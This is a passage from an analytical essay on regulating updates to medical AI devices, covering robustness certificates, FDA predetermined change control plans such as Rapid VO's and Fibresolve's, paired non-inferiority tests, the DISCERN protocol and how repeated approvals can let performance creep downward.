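The method fits a curve because failures are usually too rare to count directly, so the result depends on the curve having the right shape. When Levy and Katz tested 10,000 images, fewer than 13% produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. They report that the transformation very often solved the problem, but passing a normality test only means that the sample showed no large departure from normality. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the curve has to be accurate about six standard deviations from the average. The most extreme of 10,000 draws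 typically lies less than four away, so a sample of that size contains no data from the region on which the certificate depends.

If the scores still aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl offer two fallbacks. One is to count every possible disturbance, which is infeasible for large networks. The other is to narrow or redefine the input domain until the scores are normally distributed. For language models, where random typing errors often break the normality assumption, they suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, as *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) did. But users will still make typing errors, which a certificate for synonyms doesn't cover. Levy and Perl do require the developer to flag whatever remains uncertified. Even so, the authority was supposed to choose the domain according to the hazard, and this fallback would base the choice on the tool's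 limits instead.

### The emergency brake

For the camera system of an automatic emergency brake, Levy and Perl divide aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise:

Σ (share of time exposed to condition i) × (failure probability under condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

They treat noise as always present but give no exposure figures for glare or scratches. Suppose that glare is present for 10% of driving time and scratches for 1%. The authority could then allow failure probabilities of 0.4 × 10⁻⁹ under noise, 4 × 10⁻⁹ under glare and 20 × 10⁻⁹ with scratches, which add up to exactly the limit of 10⁻⁹ when weighted by exposure. If the cars were sold in a sunnier region, where glare is present for 30% of driving time, the total would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ without any change to the software. Testing more images wouldn't reveal this, because the exposures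 are estimates about roads and weather.

The units also don't match, because RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and errors on successive images are likely to be related. Levy and Perl don't explain how to convert the per-image probability into a per-hour figure.

The case study contains no test images, error counts or computed bound. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and say that full validation would require repeatedly certifying a deployed system as it is updated. The case study therefore shows how the paperwork would fit together, but provides no evidence yet that a braking system could pass.

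### Random disturbances and the failures that matter

A regulator of emergency brakes wants to know how often the car will fail to stop for a pedestrian, but the proposed bound covers only failures caused by a random disturbance.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) shows how much a classifier's ordinary error rate can differ from the failure rate in a robustness test. Its image classifier labelled 93.7% of test images correctly, an error rate of 6.3%. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91% by category, so the measured failure rates were at most 0.48%. The scores don't count the ordinary errors, which were at least 13 times as frequent. The scores also had a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so even the best category would support an upper bound of only about 5% on its failure rate.

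When a robustness score leaves out misclassified images, an update can raise the score by making the model worse. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, but gets ten of them wrong after one disturbance in ten. Its average robustness is 99%. If an update makes the model misclassify those ten images even without a disturbance, they drop out of the calculation and the score rises to 100%. The obvious fix is to count these errors as failures, or to set a separate limit on them.

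The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks. RoMA treats failures as random malfunctions, such as those a scratched lens might cause. This is reasonable for estimating everyday reliability, and Levy and Perl state this restriction explicitly. But an attacker looks for a rare disturbance that causes a failure and then uses it every time, so a very low average failure rate offers little protection.

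The bound also doesn't apply to conditions outside the input domain. Levy and Perl propose that a monitor in the car detect such conditions and trigger a fallback manoeuvre. The monitor would need its own evidence, since the bound assumes that someone has already recognized which conditions it covers.

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the developer materially updates the system or its operating domain changes. They don't define "materially", though the definition would determine how many updates get tested. By contrast, FDA required the maker of IDx-DR to describe in a protocol how large a technical change would require a new 510(k).

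The measurement still has some use despite these limits, because cameras do get scratched. A regulator could reasonably demand a bound on such failures alongside an ordinary accuracy test, though the bound would be a poor substitute for that test.

### Can the company be trusted with the test?

The developer usually chooses the data and proposes the endpoint, and both choices can change the result substantially. An almost identical version of the retina software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to less experienced photographers and a stricter reference standard. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz used only pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, for their airplane category, which got the highest robustness score, as they expected. Nobody was cheating in either case, but a company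 could make similar choices to get a flattering figure.

Independent testing is the natural answer, and the retina trial is an example. The company paid for the trial, but FDA advised on the endpoints and the reading centre graded the images without seeing the software's output. An outside firm locked the software, held the results and kept the company away from both until the data were final. This arrangement is good for a first authorization, but enrolment alone took from January to July 2017, so a company that updates every month could not repeat it for each version. When FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR in 2022, the evidence came from the original trial's data (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*).

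A sequestered test set would be faster. An independent body would hold labelled cases that the developer never sees, run each new version on them and return little more than a pass or a fail. This would prevent the company from training on the cases or choosing convenient ones. Somebody would still have to pay to collect the cases and replace them as clinical practice changes, and a company that submits enough versions can learn something about the cases even from pass-or-fail results.

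A fixed threshold also rewards changes that improve the score without improving the product. The original version of RoMA ignores low-confidence errors, on the assumption that the system would warn its operator. A developer could therefore get a perfect robustness score by rescaling the model's outputs so that its confidence never exceeded 0.6, even though the model would still give the same wrong answers. A regulator can prevent this by also limiting how often the system issues warnings. The retina trial guarded against similar tricks by requiring adequate specificity as well as sensitivity, since a program that flags every patient has perfect sensitivity. It also reported how often the software produced a result (96.1%).

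Failed attempts are harder to police. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tests it on twenty fresh samples has a 64% chance of at least one pass, and could submit only that one. If the developer had to disclose every test, the regulator could correct for the repeated attempts. Clinical trials already have public registers for this purpose, although registration is sometimes late. The company behind IDx-DR registered the endpoints for a successor's study 26 days after enrolment began, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A test on stored images is much easier to hide than a trial with hundreds of patients. An independent holder of the test set could solve most of this problem by logging every submission.

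FDA's practice so far suggests that officials can have a pass mark and still use judgement, which eases the remaining worry that they would stop asking whether the mark measures the right thing. According to Innolitics's summary of the file, the agency cleared another retinopathy device even though one specificity figure fell slightly below its preset goal. The stated reason was that sensitivity was high, so the software would not miss patients with disease. An automatic pass/fail rule would have rejected the device unless someone with authority made an exception.

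Levy and Perl reply that a public threshold makes the judgement visible, so those affected can contest it. That is an advantage over a goal that FDA redacts. But the judgement also needs revisiting when a product's use changes. An error rate that is tolerable for a stroke alert while radiologists promptly read every scan may become intolerable if hospitals start to rely on the alert and radiologists read the unflagged scans later. Every new version could then pass the same test even though missed strokes did more harm.

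## Changes agreed in advance in medical device rules

The argument for accepting bounds depends on the assumption that approving a procedure once can replace reviewing each version. American device law provides the fullest test of that assumption because it lets FDA authorize a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), along with a device.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

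A plan is useful only for changes that FDA would otherwise review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency's main guidance on the subject, restates the ordinary rules. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For devices that need premarket approval, the route for the riskiest products, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval. The maker first judges how significant a change is, and for smaller changes it usually only has to keep a record. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily shift its sensitivity, so retraining will often need a submission.

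FDA proposed such plans in an April 2019 discussion paper and began authorizing them before Congress had legislated on them. In February 2020, for example, it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for modifying it. On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the device statute, under which a change consistent with an authorized plan needs no new submission. FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) compared the two and found few differences, the most noticeable being that the final title covers all AI, not only machine learning. FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the same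 three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

The statute requires a planned change to keep the device within its intended use, and a device cleared through a 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. Congress also limited which version competitors can use as a comparison, to guard against gradual decline across companies. Suppose the sixth version of a stroke alert, released under a plan, is slightly worse than the first. A competitor seeking clearance by showing equivalence must compare its product with the first version, unless FDA has cleared the sixth in a later submission.

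### What goes into a plan

A plan starts by describing the planned modifications. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting more scanners, adding an input such as the patient's age, and sometimes using the device in a particular group of patients for whom data were scarce before. The maker also states how often it expects to release updates, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA is willing to consider plans for models that update themselves, but it warns that these plans are more complex and suggests that the maker limit how far such updates can go.

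Most of the detail belongs in the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the maker will collect new cases, how experts will establish the right answers, and how the maker will keep test cases away from its developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
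- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a change, such as a certain amount of new data or a drop in performance.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the study design, the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, meaning the results, fixed before testing, that a new version must reach.
- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how it monitors the device afterwards and whether it can return to an earlier version.

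Under data management, FDA asks how newer cases will complement or replace older ones, so that the test keeps reflecting current patients and standards of care. It also asks what will stop developers from learning about the test set if they use it several times. Deciding who supplies the right answers is becoming harder as companies start to use language models as judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the guidance calls for a justified reference standard but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA would expect the same independence from these judges as from human adjudicators.

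The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately can interact badly. For example, a stroke alert might work well with a new scanner, but retraining it on images from other scanners could make it less accurate on the new scanner's images.

FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's submission and can ask for revisions. If FDA and the company can't resolve the plan's deficiencies, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorized. After authorization, the company keeps the test results for each update in its files. FDA wants the company to generate the same information it would have submitted without a plan. If the company later submits some other change, it has to summarize the updates it has already made, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were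 adequate.

The evidence for an update can be as good as it would be in a submission, but FDA staff may never read it unless an inspector asks for the file. This matters because FDA's reasons for refusing Harrison.ai's petition suggest that companies often don't test their products well. Agreeing on a protocol beforehand can prevent mistakes in the design of a test, but it does much less to prevent mistakes in carrying the test out, such as labelling cases wrongly.

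### What FDA asks of the statistics

FDA's guidance lists example questions for the company to answer but sets no required confidence level, sample size or pass mark. FDA asks how the company will determine the sample size, which high-risk groups it will examine separately, and how it will make sure that better sensitivity doesn't come with an unacceptable loss of specificity. It also asks whether the main analysis will include every patient or leave out those whose cases departed from the study protocol, and what clinical considerations led to the acceptance criteria. If the experts who supply the right answers sometimes err, FDA asks whether their errors are independent of the software's. The test will overstate how well the software works if experts and software tend to miss the same faint blockages.

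FDA also recommends that the company compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original limits how far performance can slip over a series of updates. But none of the example questions covers how the chance of a false pass grows with the number of updates.

The guidance includes hypothetical plans, which set quite different kinds of pass mark:

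| Device | Planned change | What the new version has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original's |
| Ultrasound aid for the shoulder | Retraining for accuracy | Significantly higher sensitivity and specificity |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Support for more X-ray machines | Performance statistically equivalent to that on the machines already supported |
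| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection | Sensitivity and specificity no lower than a set level |

Only the last of these resembles a simple bound. The alarm software has to pass a non-inferiority test, in which the margin is the largest loss of performance that still counts as no worse. A version whose sensitivity fell from 90% to 85% could meet a floor of 80% or stay within a margin of 10 points, but it would fail if the plan required an improvement. FDA's examples use letters in place of percentages. FDA also doesn't define "statistically equivalent", and a company might read it as the absence of a significant difference. Almost any two versions would then count as equivalent if the test were small enough.

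### When a version fails, and what users learn

The protocol should state that if a version misses its acceptance criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the company will record the failure and not release the change. However, FDA allows the company to repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when, say, a hospital sent corrupted files. But repeating the test also gives the version another chance to pass by luck, so the reliability of the result depends largely on how strictly the company investigates its own failure.

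If a company releases a change that departs from the agreed plan, FDA would generally treat the product as adulterated and misbranded. The agency can then seize the product or ask a court for an injunction. A company may always decide not to make a planned change, or submit it for ordinary review instead.

FDA recommends disclosing the plan to users in the labelling and warning them that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, what data the company used and how well the current version performs. Most of this is advice, though the statute lets FDA require some of it, including notifying people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The public summary of the device should also list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements.

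Telling users about an update helps little if the information doesn't reach the people who rely on the output. Under the plan for Rapid VO, a stroke alert, the maker notifies the hospital's installation personnel and supplies updated labelling with current performance figures and a version history. The stroke specialist who receives the alerts would learn of a drop in sensitivity only from those personnel or by reading the labelling.

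### A plan with figures

The public summary for Rapid VO, which FDA published with its clearance letter, is detailed enough to show how a plan works. It permits four types of change, all limited to CT scans of blood vessels:

1. The maker can adjust how the software reads image files, without changing the model.
2. It can retrain the model to support new scanners or new methods of reconstructing images.
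3. It can retrain on more data if sensitivity or specificity drifts by more than 10%.
4. It can make the software faster, provided that every test case gets the same result as before.

The company tests a retrained version on the original cases, the new cases and the two combined. The lower ends of the intervals for overall sensitivity and specificity must stay at 80% or above, and the new version must be non-inferior in each subgroup. The subgroups are defined by scanner manufacturer, age, sex, location of the blockage and thickness of the image slices.

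The overall pass mark is much lower than the cleared version's performance. That version found 108 of 113 blockages, a sensitivity of 95.6%, and correctly left 153 of 169 other scans unflagged. With the same number of scans and the same type of interval, a retrained version could still pass with 14 missed blockages instead of 5 and 23 false alarms instead of 16. A larger test would let an even worse version pass, because its interval would be narrower. With 1,000 blockages, a version that missed 175 could pass, whereas the cleared version would miss about 44 at its observed rate. An 80% floor on its own would therefore let a maker replace the cleared version with a much less accurate one.

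Much of that margin disappears under a broader definition of a blockage. The main analysis left out 32 patients with a severely narrowed artery. Another analysis by the company apparently counted them as positive cases too. Sensitivity was then 86.9%, and the lower end of the interval was 80.4%. By the same calculation, one more missed case would have brought the lower end below 80%. A plan that fixes the threshold but leaves any doubt about which patients count would give the company a lot of freedom in how it meets that threshold.

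The subgroup tests presumably provide most of the protection against a decline, but the summary doesn't give their margins. Some subgroups are also too small for a demanding test. Suppose the margin for blockages of the basilar artery is 10 percentage points, and the company reuses its 19 scans of such blockages. If the new version finds one blockage that the old one missed and misses one that the old one found, the two are equally sensitive in the test. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +15 points, so the new version fails. The company needs either many more basilar scans or a margin so wide that it offers little protection. The original test had only three scans with a blockage from Toshiba scanners.

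The plan requires future versions to be non-inferior for patients aged 18 to 65 and for those over 65, but the published baseline table splits patients at 40 and 60. FDA may well have the missing figures and margins, since the summary is a shortened version of the company's file, but outsiders can't use the summary to check whether a later version passed.

Another concern is the drift threshold in the third type of change. Retraining would begin only after sensitivity fell more than 10% from its original level, to below about 86%, and only if the company had labelled enough recent scans to detect the drop.

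### An update released under a plan

Change plans are easier to find than published results of updates made under them. An exception is Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. FDA authorized the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Staff of the company that makes Fibresolve co-wrote the paper.

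The change was more than routine retraining. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another type of neural network, which uses the scan along with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (a measure of how much air a person can breathe out), and combines the two models' outputs. When the extra information is missing, the software uses the first version. A regulator might well hesitate to approve new kinds of patient data and a new architecture in advance, but FDA had the chance to consider this addition when it reviewed the plan.

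The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. It met the plan's criteria, which were sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80% and a loss of no more than 10 points on either measure. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are modest and not statistically significant. The test therefore gives good evidence that the update did little harm on average, but only weak evidence that it helped.

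The 10-point margin comes from the first version's results. Its sensitivity was 41.0% and the lower end of the interval was 31.0%, so the company treated anything above the lower end as no worse. If the original study had included half as many patients, the interval would have been wider and the margin roughly 14 points, so less evidence about the old version would have allowed a larger loss of sensitivity in the new one. A margin based on how many missed diagnoses doctors would tolerate doesn't have this problem.

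Results from the same 300 patients had also supported the first authorization. None of them were in the training data, and testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But the company already knew how its first version had done on them, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the test isn't an independent validation. Using the cohort twice seems acceptable, but the result for a tenth version would be much weaker evidence of how it performs on new patients. A fixed cohort also can't be used to detect changes in patients or scanners since 2018, when the original data collection ended.

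### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In radiology, where most AI devices are, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with plans up to April 2026, against 870 distinct AI products on FDA's list. Adoption is growing, since 22 of the 34 were cleared in 2025.

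Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, and they attribute the low numbers to barriers that nobody has yet identified. One possible reason is that a plan takes work up front, while a Special 510(k) can handle an occasional change in about a month. A company that updates its product once a year would gain little from a plan. Acceptance criteria are also hard to write for improvements that engineers haven't thought of yet.

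In radiology, most planned changes involve retraining the algorithm on new data, optimizing it, or making it compatible with more equipment. A repeated test is most convincing for these kinds of changes because the task and the right answers stay the same.

Public summaries of these plans vary widely in detail. Among the 43 plans, 90% of the summaries listed the planned changes, 83% described a protocol, 74% explained how the company would notify users and 72% included an impact assessment. A summary can describe a protocol without giving any numbers for it. For example, the summary for Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, brain scan software that FDA cleared in June 2026, says the company plans to retrain the software on more examples of certain types of bleeding and adjust the thresholds for them. A new version has to meet "predefined acceptance criteria" and avoid "unacceptable degradation", but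 the summary defines neither term. It reports the goals that the original version met, including an average error in measured volume below 7.5 millilitres at the upper end of the interval, but doesn't say whether updates have to meet the same goals.

The radiology review scored each plan's public documents on eight items, and the average score was 5. None of the summaries disclosed continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. Rapid VO's summary, which appeared after the review's cut-off date, gives a figure for drift, so practice may be improving.

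It can even be hard to tell whether a device has a plan. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the summary and FDA's public database disagreed in some respect, and the reviewers had to resolve the difference by hand. In one case the clearance letter itself was wrong. FDA told Brainomix in April 2023 that the clearance of its stroke alert covered a change plan, but the company had never submitted one. FDA sent a correction in June 2024.

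All these figures are counts of plans, not updates. Because an update made under a plan doesn't need a submission, the clearance database won't normally show how many updates companies have released, how many versions failed their tests or how often companies repeated a test. Those numbers would be the best evidence on whether approving a procedure once works as well as reviewing each version. FDA could collect them cheaply by asking every company with a plan for a short annual report.

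### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

In the European Union, most medical AI falls under both the device regulation and the AI Act. Under the device regulation, private organizations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices and oversee changes to them, partly by auditing the maker's quality management system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a "substantial modification", unless the provider had already defined the change during the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

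The exception resembles an American change plan but is less developed. The AI Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give about a future change, and its concept of a substantial modification doesn't match any concept in the device regulation. The European guidance on significant changes to devices covers only products that still rely on certificates issued under older law. A retrained model could therefore count as a predefined change under the AI Act and still need the notified body's agreement under the device regulation. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* cites guidance from 2025 on how the two laws interact, which discusses change plans. The paper also says that further international guidance is coming. The European Commission proposed revisions to both laws in late 2025, so how they interact will depend partly on the outcome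 of those proposals.

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and its American and Canadian counterparts jointly published five principles (Citeline, *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*). Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. These aims are sensible, but a company couldn't work out from them whether a sensitivity of 85% is good enough.

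Since 2020, a company has been able to ask Japan's regulator to confirm a plan for changing an approved device. When the company later makes a change within the plan, it files a notification instead of applying for a new approval. The notification is a useful difference from the American system, because the regulator at least learns that an update has happened.

In each of these systems, a company supports an update by describing the change beforehand and testing it with a method suited to that change. None of them gives a company general permission to release any version that meets a numerical bound.

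### Good results that don't count

FDA's hypothetical cases show that these rules are far from accepting a statistical bound by itself. In one, the maker of software that checks feeding tubes trains it to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs. Even with the same accuracy, a false alarm about a collapsed lung could be more harmful than one about a feeding tube, because doctors may respond by inserting a chest tube.

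In another, the maker of the intensive care alarm finds that its retrained model can predict that a patient will become unstable. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate are no worse than before. FDA would again require a submission before the company could advertise the new ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

An even stricter example involves software that recommends ventilator settings. The company makes exactly the change its plan describes but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission even if the model performs very well, because a result measured against a different standard doesn't show that the model met the agreed criterion.

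*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly lists autonomous learning, new intended uses and unrestricted replacement of the model as changes that plans exclude. The last exclusion is a particular problem for products built on a model that another company supplies and updates on its own schedule.

Device law therefore supports the premise that an approved procedure can stand in for review, but only for changes the regulator considered when it approved the procedure. Under a plan like Rapid VO's, the maker of a stroke alert could release a retrained version every month if each one passed the agreed tests. A version that also used patients' records would have to go back to FDA, unless the plan specified those records and how to test them.

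## Testing a new version against the old, once and many times

If the maker of a stroke alert releases a retrained version every month, it has to show each time that the new version is about as good as the old one. A single comparison can take fairly few resources, but the case for accepting statistical bounds also depends on error staying controlled over a long series of comparisons.

### What a non-inferiority test has to show

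Let Δ be the error rate of the new version minus that of the old one, so a positive Δ means that the new version is worse. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the loss is too large:

Δ ≥ ε

The new version passes if the data contradict the assumption clearly enough. In practice, this means that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for Δ lies below the margin ε. A version that is worse by the full margin then passes at most 5% of the time.

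This puts the burden of proof on the company, since a small test gives a wide interval, which fails. A test for a significant difference instead gives the company an incentive to run a small test. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, treats models retrained on new data. If performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version, the change is major and the company has to submit it for review. Otherwise the company manages the change itself.

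Suppose the registered version got 90 of 100 scans right and the new version gets 83 of another 100 right. The difference isn't statistically significant, so unless the regulator also demands a larger test, nobody outside the company would review a version that may well be 7 points worse. A company that ran a much larger test and found a clear improvement would have to submit the new version for review.

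### Running both versions on the same cases

If the maker tests both versions on the same scans, neither can score worse just because it happened to get a harder set. Only the scans that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the comparison.

Suppose both versions of a stroke alert are right about 90% of the time and disagree on 5% of scans. The alert only reports whether there is a blockage, so when the versions disagree, exactly one is right. If both are tested on the same 1,000 scans, the new version might be right in 25 of the 50 disagreements. The upper end of the interval for Δ is then 1.2 points, so the new version passes if the margin is 2 points. If each version were tested on a separate set of 1,000 scans, with the same accuracy, the upper end would be 2.2 points and the new version would fail.

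A paired test needs roughly this many cases:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ρ / ε²

where ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing a version that is exactly as good as the old one. With 5% disagreement and a 2-point margin, the maker needs about 770 scans. For a test on separate sets, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 takes the place of ρ, and the maker needs about 2,800 scans per version.

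The reduction in scans depends on the two versions making mostly the same mistakes. If they made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 18% of scans, and the paired test would also need about 2,800 scans, although both versions could use the same ones. The number needed also depends on the true difference between the versions, which nobody knows beforehand. For the same chance of passing, the maker needs about 340 scans if the new version is 1 point better and about 3,100 if it is 1 point worse, which the margin allows.

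Only scans that show a blockage count toward sensitivity. The hospital network described earlier had 220 patients with such blockages in twelve months, so it would take three and a half years to collect 770. The test set for Rapid VO, the stroke alert with a published change plan, had 113 such cases, which at the same disagreement rate would support a margin of about 5 points, but not 2. A company that wants to test sensitivity every month with a tight margin therefore needs data from many hospitals, or it must reuse old cases.

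### Labels only where the versions disagree

Running software on a scan costs far less than having neuroradiologists establish the right answer. In the paired test above, they would need to label only the scans on which the versions disagree, about 39 of the 770. On the rest, both versions are right or both are wrong, so those scans don't affect the difference between them.

Balachandran builds a complete protocol on this observation. The protocol, DISCERN (short for disagreement-supported certification), runs both versions on live cases and uses the inequality

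|Δ| ≤ Bρ

where B is the largest possible loss on a single case. If answers are simply right or wrong, B is 1, so two versions that disagree on 0.5% of cases can't differ by more than 0.5 points in their error rates.

In the label-free stage, the company counts how often the versions disagree and calculates an upper bound on ρ. Once B times that bound falls below the tolerance (Balachandran's term for the margin), the company can release the new version without any expert labels.

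If the versions disagree too often for that, the company moves to the labelled stage. It draws a random sample of the disagreements, and experts label each one with the right answer. Each labelled case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so if experts label a fifth of the disagreements, each labelled case counts five times. This gives an interval for Δ. The company may release the new version once the interval's upper end is below the tolerance, and must raise an alarm if the lower end rises above zero. The intervals in both stages are anytime-valid, so the company can check them as often as it likes.

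The company can let another AI model pick the disagreements that look most suspicious. If that model is bad, the company wastes labels, but the interval stays valid. But the company may not select cases by how they turned out. For example, if experts label a scan because the hospital complained about the result, the estimate becomes biased.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new versions, using data with known answers. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of updates that were truly within the tolerance finished without any labels. The 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling every case with the same type of interval. DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 cases in 651 of the 660 runs where the new version was at least 2 points worse, and it raised none in the 2,406 runs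 where the new version was no worse.

The 56% depends heavily on the mix of updates. Many were minor, such as storing the model's weights with less precision, and the median disagreement was 0.05% or less for every harmless type. The second version of Fibresolve, the lung software discussed earlier, changed the result for at least 6 of 300 patients, or 2%, so the label-free stage could not have certified that update at a tolerance of 1 point. The type of change also doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. One method of compressing a model, which engineers might assume to be as safe as storing weights less precisely, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

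Stroke software has a more serious limitation, because ρ covers all scans and most show no blockage. In the hospital network, 5.7% of patients had a blockage. If two versions disagree on 0.5% of scans, overall accuracy can fall by at most 0.5 points. But if every disagreement is a newly missed blockage, sensitivity falls by almost 9 points. To rule out a 2-point loss of sensitivity without labels, the company would have to show that the versions disagree on fewer than about 1 scan in 900. It could instead give missed blockages more weight, but this raises B, so the label-free stage would certify fewer updates.

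The guarantee also holds only if cases keep coming from the same population. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of change, the intervals missed the true value in about 16% of runs, above the 5% limit. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases fixed most of this.

The guarantee does not cover open-ended text. The inequality requires identical answers to get identical scores, and it is useful only if identical answers are common. Two versions of a program that drafts radiology reports would word almost every report differently, so ρ would be close to 100% and the inequality would allow any loss. Balachandran extends the method to losses that change smoothly with a numerical output, but explicitly leaves out text whose quality someone has to judge. DISCERN can therefore certify an update to a language model that sorts documents into categories, but not an update to a chatbot.

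### How small losses and false passes add up

Repeated updates can make a product much worse even when the margin for each one seems strict, a problem known in drug trials as bio-creep. If each version only has to stay within 2 points of the last one, ten updates can each lose 1.9 points, all pass, and leave the product 19 points worse.

A company would need very large tests to get all ten versions through. A version that loses 1.9 points has only about a 6% chance of passing the paired test with 770 scans. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger, since a version that loses 1 point has about a 34% chance of passing. If a company proposed one such version every month, about four would pass in a year and the product would get about 4 points worse, even though none of the tests had given a wrong result.

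If a company tests twenty updates that are all worse than the old version by the full margin, the chance that at least one passes by mistake is 64%, the same as when a developer tests a single bad version twenty times. If only four of the twenty are that bad, the chance is 19%. The risk therefore depends on the updates the company proposes, which a regulator can't know when it approves the procedure.

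One remedy is to set a total error rate for the series of updates and divide it among them. Balachandran suggests making the k-th update's share proportional to 1/k². With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. Later tests need more data. In the paired example, the first update would need about 920 scans and the tenth about 2,300, which seems a modest burden for protection over the product's lifetime.

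This schedule makes it unlikely that any update will pass with a loss above the tolerance. Balachandran's claim that it rules out bio-creep is true only in that sense. Ten updates that each lost 1.9 points could still pass, and all ten verdicts would be correct, because each loss is within the tolerance. To prevent this, a regulator has to change what the new version is compared with.

### Approval policies with an error budget

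Feng and colleagues address both problems together in their 2019 paper on approval policies. A developer proposes a new version at each time point, say every month, and then has a limited time to show on newly collected cases that the version is acceptable. An acceptable version is better than the comparison version in either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse in the other.

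Their simulations include four simple policies:

- **Lock** the first version and never update it.
- **Approve everything** the developer proposes.
- **Compare with the first version**, using a test with a 5% error rate.
- **Compare with the latest approved version**, also with a 5% error rate.

The other two policies limit bad approvals. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Under this definition, a series of 1.9-point losses can't continue for long. With a 2-point margin, the second update would already count as a bad approval because it would be 3.8 points below the original.

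The aACP-BAC policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time points. Each proposal uses up part of the 0.2, and the developer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. If the developer divided the 0.2 evenly among 15 proposals, each test would have an error rate of about 1.3%, instead of the 5% under the simple policies. The policy compares a proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, the policy needs no further correction for the number of comparisons.

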